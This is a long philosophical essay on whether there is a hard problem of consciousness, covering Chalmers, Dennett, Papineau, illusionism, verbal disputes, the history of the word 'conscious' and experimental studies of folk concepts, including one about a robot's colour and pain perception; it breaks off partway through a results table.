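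According to Chalmers, once physicists have explained what heat does, only the sensation of hotness remains, and they can leave that to a theory of consciousness. A theorist of consciousness can't set experience aside in this way, because it is what the theory has to explain. Paul Churchland imagined someone who objects that physics omits the "luminescence" of light, and who can conceive of a universe physically like ours in which everything is dark. Chalmers replies that such a universe makes sense only if light travels as usual but nobody sees anything, so the example is persuasive only because it relies on the problem of experience.

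Chalmers's treatment of water shows where Rosenthal and Weisberg's comparison goes wrong. He claims that someone who knew all the physical facts and understood the everyday word "water" could work out that water is H₂O, because those facts determine which substance fills the lakes, freezes in winter and so on. He also claims that the same person could *not* work out the facts about experience. He therefore allows as much theory as anyone likes, and does not ask us to see by untutored intuition that water is H₂O.

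Rosenthal and Weisberg can still say that nobody knows what a finished theory would let us work out. Chalmers thinks we already know that a physical theory would let us derive only facts about structure and function, because physical theories describe only structures and how they change. If he is right, and if experience is something more than structure and function, then the case of experience differs from that of water. Comparing the two cases can't show whether experience is something more.

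### Dennett's "hard question"

In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) proposes replacing the hard problem with the question of what something causes, enables or changes once it enters consciousness. He thinks scientists neglect this question because they follow signals inwards from the senses and stop when they find the brain activity that goes with being conscious of something. Their experiments also restrict people to a tiny part of what they can do. Someone asked to press a button on hearing a tone could instead have remembered a tune, made a joke or wondered what was for lunch. Dennett considers this freedom the most remarkable feature of human consciousness and thinks that explaining it piece by piece will leave no hard problem.

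Part of Dennett's case is that the eye converts light into nerve signals, but nothing further in turns these back into colours. A DVD needs a screen because its makers designed the recording as instructions for recreating colours, whereas the brain needs only to use the information. Dennett compares what happens in the brain to the "glue" in TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program. This glue sits between words and stretches or shrinks to make a line fit the page. It isn't sticky, and we can say what it is just by describing what it does to the layout. Dennett suggests that the brain might similarly have virtual paint that represents colours without having any.

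Most people who believe in experience can accept that nothing in your head turns red when you look at a tomato. They claim only that *seeing* the tomato feels like something. A complete answer to Dennett's question "and then what happens?" would be a list of effects, so Chalmers would treat it as an answer to the easy problems. Still, the question is a useful challenge to anyone who talks about qualia. If a quale affects what people think and do, we should be able to say what the effect is, and if it has no effect, it is hard to see how it could be the reason we talk about it.

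### Who assumes what is in dispute?

Dennett's direct argument that there are only functions to explain is introspective. In his 1996 reply he lists what impresses him about his consciousness: his delight and dismay, his sinking feelings of foreboding, his inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once, and the way a vivid memory of a loved one's death can move him to tears. He says that these are all functions or dispositions to perform functions, and that without them nothing would be left except some people's odd conviction that something remains.

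Chalmers objects that it is far from obvious that delight and foreboding are purely functional, and that to assume they are is to assume the conclusion. He also thinks the list omits the most obvious items, such as the visual field and the experience of emotion. Even if the subtraction works, it does not prove much. Gregg Rosenberg suggested a comparison with colour, which has hue, saturation and brightness. If we take away the hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains, but it does not follow that colour is only hue.

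Dennett makes the same charge against Chalmers. Physicists had independent evidence for treating mass and charge as basic, he argues, but Chalmers's only evidence for adding experience to the list is that there is experience. Dennett compares this to "cutism", the proposal that cuteness is a basic property of the universe because some things are just plain cute. Chalmers answers that experience is one of the things we have to explain, not something he introduces to explain something else, just as our evidence for space and time is already about space and time.

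Chalmers largely concedes the circularity. He writes that his arguments "take the existence of consciousness for granted", in a sense of the word that he has explicitly separated from any function. He defends this by placing the burden of proof on Dennett's side. He again cites informal surveys, which he says favour his view even at Tufts, Dennett's university, and notes that Dennett himself calls his position counterintuitive. Chalmers therefore thinks Dennett's side needs to give a positive argument that does not assume its conclusion, and he finds hardly any.

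Popular opinion can show which side has more to explain, but not whether the premise is true. It does weaken Churchland's charge that the definition is proprietary, because people seem to grasp the question without training in anyone's terminology. Still, neither side has an argument that should persuade someone who rejects its starting point. Chalmers himself expects the division to last, and suggests that the two camps should eventually agree to disagree and get on with their own research.

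### A gap between concepts

Many physicalists agree with Chalmers that "experience" does not mean a function, that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, and that zombies are conceivable, but they reject his conclusion and hold that experiences are physical states. Papineau says in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that most physicalists now hold this position, which is called a posteriori physicalism. An earlier generation of physicalists thought every concept of a conscious state was functional, so they had to maintain that Mary learns nothing. Papineau considers that reply a failure.

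Papineau explains the gap by the way we think about our own experiences. We can think of the same brain state in the language of neuroscience or through a phenomenal concept, which picks it out by our having, remembering or imagining the experience. His first account compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. When you quote a word, you display the word itself, and in the same way you can think "the experience: ..." and fill the blank with the experience or an imagined copy of it. Mary could not fill the blank for red until she left her room. She then gained a new way of thinking about a state she already knew under its scientific description.

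Mary can surely think, truly, "I am not having *that* experience now", but she couldn't if every such thought had to contain the experience or an imagined copy of it, as Papineau's earlier account implied. His newer account starts from how we think about things we perceive. When you notice a bird in the garden, your brain stores a sensory template of it. The template becomes active when you see the bird again or picture it, and information about the bird accumulates in it over time. Papineau models phenomenal concepts on such perceptual concepts, and he says this leaves room for Mary's thought.

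Philosophers call this approach the phenomenal concept strategy. If it works, we cannot reason from a physical description of the brain to a thought that uses a phenomenal concept, even though both are about the same thing. This would explain why zombies are conceivable without implying that they are possible. It would also explain why there seems to be a gap in nature when the gap is only between two ways of thinking.

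Chalmers's main objection in 1997 was that a posteriori physicalists assume that consciousness is identical to something physical without deriving the identity. Geneticists did not need a special hypothesis that genes are DNA, because it followed from what DNA does. A posteriori physicalists cannot derive their identity this way, so they have to take it as a basic fact. Chalmers says that elsewhere in science only fundamental laws are basic in this sense, and that calling such a law an "identity" hides the fact that the theory has added one. Papineau had argued in 1996 that identities are not the kind of thing we explain, so there is no reason *why* Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain. Chalmers replies that someone with all the physical facts could at least work out that he is.

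Rosenthal and Weisberg disagree with Chalmers about most things, but they make almost the same objection. They say that scientists have historically accepted such identities only after finding a theory that explained them, as quantum chemistry did for chemical compounds. The phenomenal concept strategy is a reply to both objections, since it offers a reason why an identity between consciousness and something physical would be impossible to derive even if it were true.

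Chalmers later attacked the strategy itself with a dilemma. The physicalist says that our thinking has some feature, such as the use of phenomenal concepts, that explains why we face a gap. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a creature that is physically just like us but lacks this feature:

- If we can, the physical facts do not explain why we have the feature. The gap has only moved, from experience to phenomenal concepts.
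- If we can't, then zombies have the feature too. But zombies are not in our situation, since we know that we have experiences and they have none to know about. So the feature does not explain our situation.

Papineau accepts the dilemma. A physicalist can do this because "phenomenal concept" has two readings. If a phenomenal concept must involve a real experience, then we can conceive of zombies that lack phenomenal concepts. But this is the original gap again, and the physicalist explains it in the same way. If phenomenal concepts are instead described by their structure and their role in thought, then zombies have them, and zombies would puzzle over consciousness and insist on a gap just as we do. The physicalist can say that the strategy was only meant to explain this puzzlement.

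This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade opponents because it relies on the strategy it is defending. Chalmers also thinks we have knowledge of our own experiences that goes beyond puzzled behaviour and puzzled judgements. But his claim that zombies are in a different situation from ours is about creatures that physicalists regard as impossible. The dilemma shows that the strategy cannot close the gap without using phenomenal concepts, but it does not show that the gap is more than conceptual.

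Papineau thinks that everyone, even before doing any philosophy, has an intuition that mind and brain are distinct, and that this intuition makes the arguments against physicalism seem more plausible than they are. If he is right, a better definition of consciousness would not remove the intuition. In a later reply to Chalmers, he considers whether the problems that philosophers discuss in journals arise because facts about experience cannot be derived from physical facts, while ordinary people find consciousness puzzling for some other reason.

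### What philosophers believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget and which appeared in print in 2023, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 30% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is not. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, which covered 100 questions. About a thousand answered the question on the hard problem, and many of them had volunteered for extra questions, so they may be more interested in the topic than philosophers in general. The survey covered philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English.

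Opinions about what consciousness is were more scattered. People could choose more than one answer:

| View of consciousness | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% |
| Dualism | 22.0% |
| Identity theory (conscious states are brain states) | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism (there is no consciousness) | 4.5% |
| Other | 22.7% |

Even if all the dualists, panpsychists and people in the "other" row accepted the hard problem, they would make up only about 52% of those who answered. So unless very different people answered the two questions, some functionalists and identity theorists must accept it too. The answers about zombies also support this. The largest group, 36.5%, thought zombies conceivable but not possible, which is the position of a posteriori physicalists, while 24.4% thought them possible and 16.4% inconceivable.

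The survey did not define "the hard problem". Some of the 62% may think that physical explanations could never fully explain experience. Others may think only that nobody has explained it yet, a claim that Rosenthal and Weisberg accept.

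## Do realists and illusionists disagree about the world or about a word?

The view that there is no consciousness seems to deny something nobody could miss, and very few of the philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured it. But those who hold it because they are physicalists agree with other physicalists about everything the world contains, so the two groups may differ only in how they use the word "consciousness".

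### What illusionists deny and what they keep

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, proposes "illusionism" as a name for the position and compares consciousness to an apparent power to move objects with the mind. We could accept that some people have this power and revise physics to make room for it. We could accept it and explain it by known forces, such as electromagnetism. Or we could decide that it is a trick and find out how they do it. Frankish sorts theories of consciousness in the same way:

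- Radical realists, such as dualists, think that experiences have felt qualities and that science must change radically to explain them.
- Conservative realists, who include most physicalists, think that experiences have felt qualities and that these are physical.
- Illusionists think that experiences have no felt qualities and try to explain why they seem to.

Illusionists accept that people see things and get hurt. On Frankish's account, a pain is a state of the nervous system that carries information about the body and affects your thoughts, wishes and mood. You can tell by introspection when you are in such a state, but introspection misses most of the detail and represents the state as having one simple quality, the way the pain feels. Frankish thinks nothing has that quality, and that there are only the physical properties that make you represent it. He calls these properties quasi-phenomenal,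 and in earlier work he called them "zero qualia". Many physicalists still believe in the "diet qualia" he rejected in that earlier work.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares consciousness to an ungainly object that, from exactly the right angle, looks like a solid triangle that cannot exist in three dimensions. Similarly, a brain state might look unremarkable to a scientist but magical to the person introspecting on it. Learning how the illusion works doesn't make it go away, and Frankish expects people to go on talking about how things feel. Someone who calls King Lear's anguish heart-breaking isn't making a mistake, even though nobody on the stage felt that anguish.

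Illusionists replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have felt qualities and why the illusion is so powerful. They can't answer that introspection has a feel of its own, because they would then have to explain a real feel. They have to explain in functional terms how the brain represents a quality that nothing has. Frankish offers no detailed theory of this, though he thinks the illusion problem is more tractable than the hard problem.

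His main argument is that felt qualities have the marks of an illusion, because they resist physical explanation and only one person can detect each of them. We also have no way of checking introspection by introspecting. A further argument, which Chalmers had stated in 1996 without endorsing it, runs as follows:

1. Science can in principle explain everything we say and believe about our experiences without mentioning anything non-physical.
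2. If we can fully explain people's beliefs about something by causes that have no connection with it, we have reason to discount those beliefs.
3. So we have reason to discount the belief that experiences have non-physical qualities.

### The meta-problem

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, asks why people think there is a hard problem, a question he calls the meta-problem. Answering it means explaining what he calls problem intuitions, such as the thought that consciousness could not be physical, or that a zombie is possible. Since people express these intuitions in speech, which is behaviour, the meta-problem is strictly one of the easy problems. It is also neutral between realism and illusionism, because everyone has to explain the intuitions, whether or not they are correct. The illusion problem is the version that arises for someone who already believes that consciousness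 is an illusion.

Chalmers has more sympathy with illusionism than with most other forms of physicalism, and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. According to *Establishing Illusionism* (2019), a paper that argues against the view, he finds it coherent but implausible and empirically false. He thinks we could explain all our judgements about consciousness and still have to explain consciousness itself.

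This depends on treating experience as a datum, as he did in his reply to Dennett. He thinks that we are directly acquainted with it, and that it would need explaining even if nobody had ever mentioned it. Frankish replies that you have to represent an experience to talk about it or even remember it, and representations can be wrong. So if acquaintance isn't representation, it can't be what makes you say you are certain.

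Frankish's reply is a good objection to using one's own certainty as evidence, but it does not show that there is nothing to be certain of. The second step of the argument above also applies only when a belief's causes are unconnected to what the belief is about. A full explanation of why people believe in the Moon would mention the Moon, so it would not discredit the belief. Chalmers suggests that consciousness may play a part in the mechanisms that produce our reports of it, or that those mechanisms may be its basis. If either is true, a solution to the meta-problem might not discredit the reports.

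The philosopher James Tartaglia argues in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that we built our physical picture of the world from conscious experience, so if our judgements about experience are completely unreliable, we have less reason to trust the picture that led us to doubt them. An illusionist can answer that perception may track apples and planets reliably even if introspection misdescribes perception. Tartaglia thinks this answer underestimates how closely perception and introspection are connected.

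### Strawson's charge

The philosopher Galen Strawson has called the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made. Shabasson (2024) quotes his reason in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*: "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain". A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but on Strawson's view an illusion of pain would itself be a pain.

Frankish answers that "seem" has two meanings. If seeming to feel pain means having an experience with the feel of pain, Strawson is trivially right. Illusionists instead mean that you represent yourself as having such an experience, which you could do without having one, just as you can believe you have won a lottery when you haven't. Assuming that nobody can represent a feel without having one amounts to assuming that illusionism is false.

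Shabasson argues that realism is incoherent. Suppose that we could be wrong about our own experiences, and that a machine could make you wrong for ten minutes. On one setting, you are in agony but aware of it as bliss, and you remember it as bliss afterwards. On the other, you are in bliss but aware of it as agony. Shabasson expects you to choose the first, which suggests that only your awareness matters. But Strawson does not believe that we can be wrong in this way, and he could say that the example only moves the feeling into your awareness, since you feel bliss if the ten minutes seem blissful to you.

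Strawson and Dennett disagreed partly about definitions. By "consciousness", Strawson meant what anyone knows from having been in pain or having smelled something. Dennett replied that consciousness exists but is not what most people think it is. He agreed that people have pains and smell things, so he was not denying the existence of what Strawson meant, unless Strawson's definition also assumes a view of its nature. Strawson thought that Dennett still used the word "consciousness" but denied the existence of what it refers to.

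### Caloric and the stars

Illusionists and a posteriori physicalists agree that everything concrete is physical. They disagree only about whether a state has to be non-physical to count as conscious. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, argue that this dispute has no correct answer. They build on Niikawa's diagnosis and try to explain how the two groups could come to attach different meanings to the same word without either making a mistake.

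Brown and Papineau think the meaning of "conscious" doesn't settle this. When people learn a word, they need enough information to know which thing it refers to. If you point at a shoe and say "that", I can't tell whether you mean this particular shoe, shoes in general or the leather. But people don't have to decide exactly which of their beliefs about the thing are part of the word's meaning. For example, chemists can leave open whether having a nucleus is part of the meaning of "atom" or just a fact about atoms, because all atoms have nuclei and so the word refers to the same things either way.

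The question of whether something is true by definition becomes pressing only when a belief that everyone took for granted turns out to be false. Eighteenth-century scientists explained heat by caloric, a fluid thought to flow from hot things to cold ones. Pre-modern astronomers thought that the stars were fixed in celestial spheres that carried them around the Earth every day. Until these beliefs were overturned, nobody needed to ask whether caloric was a fluid by definition, or whether a star was by definition fixed in a sphere.

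| Word | The belief that failed | Keeping the word | Dropping the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric | It is a fluid | "Caloric is a kind of kinetic energy" | "There is no caloric" |
| Star | It is fixed in a celestial sphere | "Stars lie at many distances from us" | "There are no stars" |
| Conscious state | It is non-physical | "Conscious states are physical states" | "There are no conscious states" |

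As their theories changed, scientists dropped the word "caloric" but kept "star". Illusionists think we should treat "conscious" like "caloric", and a posteriori physicalists think we should treat it like "star". Brown and Papineau reply that past usage did not force the choice in either case. Physicists could have said that caloric had turned out to be kinetic energy, and astronomers could have said that there had never been any stars, only distant sources of light. They say past usage does not settle what to do with "conscious" either. Until quite recently most people assumed that conscious states were non-physical, so nobody had to decide whether this was part of the word's meaning.

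Brown and Papineau's account of caloric is not entirely convincing. Caloric theorists also held that the fluid could be neither created nor destroyed. Since heat can be turned into work, accepting "caloric is kinetic energy" would have meant giving up that belief as well as the fluid. Judged by how many other beliefs survive the discovery, "conscious" looks more like "star" than "caloric". A physicalist can still say that conscious states include pains and dreams, that we know them by introspection, and that they affect what we do. This is a reason to keep the word, but Brown and Papineau can accept it as a practical reason without conceding that it settles what the word meant all along.

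The proposed indeterminacy concerns only whether conscious states must be non-physical, so it does not by itself make it unclear whether cats are conscious.

### Banning the word

How can we tell whether two people disagree about the world or only about a word? Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once we agree on this, we can only disagree about what "go round" means.

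Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression. He suggests a test:

1. Ban the expression and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it is not itself verbal, the dispute is about more than the word. If there isn't, the dispute is probably verbal.

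People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, but if people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet drop the word "planet", they will struggle to find any astronomical question that still divides them.

Banning a disputed word doesn't always show whether a disagreement is only about that word. Two people could agree about all the effects of an act and still disagree about whether anyone ought to do it. If we ban "ought", "right" and "good", they can no longer say what they disagree about, but their disagreement may still be real. Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock, and he thinks consciousness is one of them. In his view, two people might know everything about the brains and behaviour of mice and still disagree about whether mice have experiences. Dennett would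 have said that nothing was left to disagree about. So the test can't settle the dispute between Chalmers and Dennett, because they disagree about whether it applies to consciousness.

It does help with other pairs of opponents.

Chalmers, a dualist, and Papineau, a physicalist, would disagree about what the world contains even if they couldn't use "conscious", "experience", "feel" or any similar word. Papineau thinks an exact physical copy of our world would have to be a copy in every respect, and Chalmers thinks it wouldn't. Brown and Papineau accept that this disagreement is about the world, and add that we can also ask without these words whether Mary learns about a new feature of reality when she leaves her room. But if Chalmers became a physicalist he would be an illusionist, so he and Papineau would still have to settle whether to call anything conscious.

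Frankish, an illusionist, and Papineau, an a posteriori physicalist, agree about physical copies. To see what else they might disagree about, we can use another of Chalmers's methods and replace the word "conscious" with two new ones. People are conscious-A if they have the states that we recognise in ourselves as pains, sights and so on, whatever those states consist in. They are conscious-B if these states also have a quality that nothing physical could have. Frankish and Papineau agree that we are conscious-A and that nobody is conscious-B. They seem to disagree only about which of these should be called consciousness.

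Realists and illusionists might still disagree about psychology. Frankish thinks introspection represents a brain state as having a quality it lacks. An a posteriori physicalist can say that introspection merely picks the state out, and that people add the belief that it is non-physical. Mandik even considers the view that there is no general illusion, and that illusionists are under an illusion in thinking there is. We can ask these questions about how minds work without using the word "conscious". But the answers would not settle the dispute. As Brown and Papineau point out, people were also strongly inclined to think the stars were fixed in spheres, but we still say there are stars.

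An a posteriori physicalist could also claim that consciousness is a bedrock concept, and that illusionists leave out a quality that nobody can describe in other words. This claim is harder for a physicalist to defend than for Chalmers. If the quality is a physical property, illusionists already accept that it exists, and deny only that it is what we took it to be. So Brown and Papineau's diagnosis seems largely right for a posteriori physicalists and illusionists.

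Higher-order and first-order theorists disagree about whether a state can be conscious if its subject is unaware of it. *Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness* (Gottlieb, 2018) traces the dispute to their different readings of Nagel's phrase "something it is like for the subject". Higher-order theorists take it to mean that the state seems some way to its subject, which implies that the subject is aware of the state. First-order theorists take it to mean only that the subject feels some way as a result of being in the state, which doesn't imply that the subject is aware of it.

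The evidence for this is better on the higher-order side. Rosenthal says almost exactly this about the phrase, and other higher-order theorists emphasise the word "for" as if it settled the matter. They also call it obvious that a conscious state requires such awareness, so if first-order theorists meant the same thing by the phrase, they would be making an elementary mistake. Gottlieb thinks it more charitable to suppose they mean something else. He also argues that each side would accept the other's claim once it was translated. Rosenthal, for example, says a headache can last for hours even though distractions sometimes make us unaware of it. If an unnoticed headache still feels some way, he already accepts what first-order theorists are saying.

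Gottlieb then looks for another question that divides the two camps. The question of which animals are conscious doesn't, since some higher-order theorists think the required awareness is simple enough for nearly all the animals we ordinarily consider conscious to have it. The question of which brain areas matter doesn't either, since higher-order theorists disagree about that among themselves.

Gottlieb's case is weaker than Brown and Papineau's, for two reasons. Rosenthal could say that an unnoticed headache is a state that usually feels bad but at that moment feels like nothing. Chalmers also warns against relying on charity when a concept may be bedrock, because people can share such a concept and still make very different claims with it. One might say that only humans are conscious and another that flies are, and one of them would simply be wrong. Block and Rosenthal could likewise be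 using the same concept and disagreeing about GK, the patient whose brain responded to a face that he denied seeing. Block thinks he may have experienced the face, and Rosenthal thinks there was nothing it was like for him to see it.

Gottlieb suggests that the two sides may be negotiating how people *should* use the word. Sports fans who agree about every race the horse Secretariat won can still argue about whether he was an athlete, because calling him one affects how we think he should be treated. Similarly, Block and the higher-order theorist Josh Weisberg each accuse the other of using "conscious" in a merely technical sense, and each appeals to what matters to us. Weisberg doubts that a pain matters if the person who has it is wholly unaware of it, which is a substantive question they could argue about without the word "conscious".

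### Does our concept already contain the answer?

Tartaglia denies that the meaning of "conscious" was ever open. We learn what philosophers mean by the redness of an experience by contrasting it with the redness of a flower. Anybody can see the flower's colour, whereas the redness of the experience exists only for the person having it. He concludes that we conceive of experience in direct opposition to the physical. Trying to show that experiences are physical is therefore like trying to show that our ideas of a square and a circle are two ideas of the same thing. If our concept were as neutral as a posteriori physicalists say, he argues, nobody would have been puzzled by consciousness. He agrees with Frankish that physicalists have to be illusionists, though he rejects physicalism himself.

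Brown and Papineau answer that a strong inclination to believe something about experience doesn't make the belief part of the concept. They also consider an imaginary case meant to show that the belief is part of the concept. In this case, some people have non-physical souls that give them mental lives, while others are purely physical, and we are supposed to judge that only those with souls are conscious. Brown and Papineau reply that if the others showed every sign of itches and pains, we would have no reason to deny them consciousness unless we had already adopted the illusionists' definition.

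Tartaglia's argument shows that the idea of something non-physical comes naturally, but it doesn't show what people would say if they gave that idea up. Some would probably say that experience had turned out to be physical, and others that it had never existed. Brown and Papineau's account predicts roughly this split, which would count against the view that ordinary usage has already settled the question.

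### Does anything of value depend on the answer?

According to Frankish (2024), some people think that illusionists deny what gives consciousness its ethical value, and so undermine our ordinary moral attitudes. Kammerer, himself an illusionist, asks why it is wrong to cause pain if pain is bad because of how it feels and nothing really feels like anything. Chalmers points out that an illusionist who holds that consciousness is entirely an illusion and that only conscious beings matter morally must conclude that no beings matter morally.

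Other physicalists face part of this difficulty too. If "conscious" in these claims means conscious-A, illusionists can deny that consciousness is an illusion. If it means conscious-B, they can deny that only conscious beings matter, and so must any physicalist who thinks that somebody matters. Brown and Papineau make a similar point about free will. People who agree that physical laws govern every choice may disagree about whether to call any choice free, but they can all ask whether it is fair to punish anyone. Similarly, all physicalists can ask why a state of the nervous system should matter morally. One might answer that it matters because the sufferer desperately wants it to stop, and another that it matters because of how it feels, which is physical. They may then have a moral disagreement about a creature that has the state without the desire.

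Still, a verbal dispute can have practical consequences. Chalmers notes that calling an act torture can change people's attitudes to it, even if everyone agrees about what happened. Telling people that no animal is conscious could change how they treat animals, whatever philosophers meant by it. Brown and Papineau accept that there may be practical reasons to use a word one way rather than another. For example, if the witch-hunters of Salem had become convinced that the women on trial had no magical powers, there would have been strong pressure to stop calling them witches. Brown and Papineau think it more sensible to accept that conscious states are physical than to say that there is no consciousness, but they don't claim to know how the practical arguments will turn out.

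## Has the word meant the same across time, languages and speakers?

Brown and Papineau's argument concerns what people meant by "conscious" before they had to choose between physicalism and its rivals. The English word is only about four hundred years old, and its early users often used it to talk about secrets and guilt rather than colours and pains.

### From shared knowledge to private thoughts

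The Latin *conscientia* combines "with" and "knowledge". It meant both knowledge shared with another person and moral conscience. Thomas Hobbes still explained the English word "conscious" in terms of shared knowledge in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that when two or more men know the same fact, they are conscious of it to one another, which makes them good witnesses. He added that people had later used the word as a metaphor for knowing their own secret deeds and thoughts.

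According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010), the history of consciousness in its modern sense starts with Descartes. In 1641 he defined thought as everything in us of which we are immediately aware (*conscius*). The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that a baby in the womb has the power of thought without being aware of it. Descartes replied that the baby is aware of its thoughts at the time but doesn't remember them. Awareness in this sense doesn't require a second witness or involve guilt. However, at least one scholar denies that Descartes was using the word in a new way.

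The Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth used "con-sense" or "consciousness" to translate the Greek *synaisthesis*, literally "sensing with", which the ancient philosopher Plotinus had used to separate higher natures from lower ones. Cudworth rejected Descartes's view that the essence of the soul is thought, because if that were true and all thought is conscious, the soul would stop existing whenever someone slept without dreaming. John Locke agreed that the soul does not always think, but held that nobody can perceive anything "without perceiving, that he does perceive". He called this consciousness, and argued that it makes someone the same person over time.

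The philosopher Kathy Wilkes, in *yishi, duh, um in zavest* (the Slovenian version of an English essay), dates "consciousness" to 1678 and "self-consciousness" to 1690, the years on the title pages of Cudworth's and Locke's main books. The meaning was still unsettled in 1727, when an English edition of the philosopher Richard Cumberland listed three senses: the act by which a man knows his thoughts to be his own, simple sensation, and the power to begin a movement at will. Higher-order theorists today would recognise the first sense as their subject, and first-order theorists would recognise the second.

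In the early eighteenth century, Christian Wolff apparently coined the German word *Bewusstsein* for consciousness, leaving *Gewissen* for conscience. French still uses *conscience* for both. According to IAI's *The confused conceptions of consciousness*, "conscious" came to mean "awake" only in the mid-nineteenth century, though that sense may sound like the most basic one.

### How thoughts came to be unconscious

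If every thought is conscious by definition, there is no point in calling a particular thought conscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg say that writers seldom described individual thoughts that way until the later nineteenth century. In 1874 Brentano still believed that all mental states are conscious, but he denied that an unconscious one would be a contradiction. Sigmund Freud, who had attended some of Brentano's lectures, later built a psychology on unconscious states. After that, people could ask what makes one thought conscious and another not, which is the question of state consciousness.

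Wilkes, by contrast, thinks that before Descartes everyone took it for granted that there is more in the mind than we are aware of, so nobody needed a word for the unconscious. In her account, writers invented one only in reaction to Descartes. "Unconscious" appeared in English in 1751, and its equivalents appeared in German in 1776 and in French in 1850.

The two accounts draw opposite conclusions from the same idea in Aristotle. Rosenthal and Weisberg quote his remark that if we perceive, we perceive that we perceive, and think it resembles Descartes's view. Wilkes points out that Aristotle also says that if we walk, we perceive that we walk, which suggests that he was not describing a special access to the mind. Her account fits the early evidence better, since Arnauld and Cudworth both found it natural to say that the mind does things it isn't aware of. But both accounts imply that people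 began using "conscious" to sort mental states into two groups, as we do now, fairly late.

### Languages without an equivalent

Wilkes found no general equivalent of "mind" or "consciousness" in ancient Greek. The nearest word, *psyche*, covers whatever makes a living thing the kind of thing it is, so even grass has a *psyche*. Aristotle wrote about sleep, dreams, the five senses, pain, emotion and reasoning without ever grouping them as conscious. Carpenter, in *On Plato's lack of consciousness*, adds that every Greek word that seems to capture some aspect of consciousness has a distinct meaning. Translators can hide these differences. According to *Problems with 'consciousness'*, translating *sunaisthêsis* as "consciousness", as Cudworth did, implies a connection with the hard problem, and it is difficult to say whether anyone in antiquity could have stated that problem.

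The closest Chinese word is *yishi*, whose two parts both originally had to do with knowing and remembering. The philosopher Qiu Renzong described three modern uses to Wilkes:

- everything psychological, as opposed to matter, including inference and even personality
- the highest level of mental development, which depends on language and belongs only to humans
- awareness of something.

The first takes in much that English speakers wouldn't call conscious, and the second excludes animals and babies. Only the third matches any English use, and it matches just one. Croatian does have a good word for consciousness, *svijest*, but no settled word for "mind". Wilkes knew Greek well but relied on native speakers for the other two languages.

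She did not think these facts proved anything by themselves. Every language lacks words that others have, and a thing can be real long before anyone names it, as electrons and genes were. But she thought this argument was awkward for people who say consciousness is the most obvious thing in the world, because if it is as easy to notice as a tiger, it would be strange for a culture as interested in psychology as classical Athens to have overlooked it.

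However, even obvious things can lack an everyday general name. Reuter points out in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that people mostly talk at a middle level of generality. In a large collection of American English, "dog" occurs 98,847 times and "living being" 354 times, though nobody doubts that dogs are alive. Similarly, people talk about joy, itches and colours and rarely need a word for all of them. "Consciousness" occurs 21,011 times in the same collection, but roughly 13,000 of these are in academic articles and scientific blogs. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations between children and their carers, Reuter found that children said "hurt" 4,348 times but found only one use of a word like "consciousness", by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit.

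"Experience" is no better as a universal term. Reuter cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's finding that many other languages have no counterpart to the English word. So a Greek could have known what a toothache and the taste of wine are like without having a word that covered both, and he might not have seen what they had in common.

Wilkes's stronger argument does not depend on translation. She divides what English speakers call conscious into four groups: being awake, bodily sensations, perception by the senses, and thoughts and beliefs. She doubts that these belong to one natural kind, even a loose one like metals or fish, whose members share only a few important laws. For example, a pain can throb, last five minutes and be in your foot, but we rarely say such things about seeing. Each group also has unclear cases. When she asked psychologists at a conference whether a driver deep in conversation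 had been conscious of the road, they split about evenly.

This is good evidence that the everyday word covers several things, but weaker evidence against phenomenal consciousness, because a pain and the sight of the sea could differ in all these ways and still both feel like something to the person who has them.

### Companies and robots

Experimental philosophers test claims about ordinary thinking by questioning people who have not studied philosophy. Since these people may not use "consciousness" in the philosophers' sense, researchers usually ask about particular mental states and look for patterns in the answers.

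Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). A sentence about a company intending to release a product scored 6.3 on average, while "Acme Corporation experiences great joy" scored 3.7. A sentence about the company regretting a decision scored 6.1, but "Acme Corporation feels regret" scored only 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people, like philosophers, distinguish states that feel like something from states that don't.

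The last pair of sentences also differed in another way, though, because only the first said what the regret was about. Adam Arico (2010) varied the two features separately in sentences about McDonald's being upset. Adding "feeling" made no difference, but adding "about the court's ruling" made the sentence sound much more natural. Another group replicated Knobe and Prinz's result with a similar design, but found significant differences between cultures.

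Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, included seeing a colour, which the earlier studies had left out. In their stories, a simple robot called Jimmy either told colours apart or avoided something that would hurt a person. If people had the philosophers' concept, they should have treated seeing red and feeling pain alike. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

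| Question about the robot | Who answered | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Did it see red? | People without philosophical training | 5.15 |
| Did it see red? | People with philosophical training | 3.48 |
| Did it feel pain? | People without philosophical training | 2.54 |

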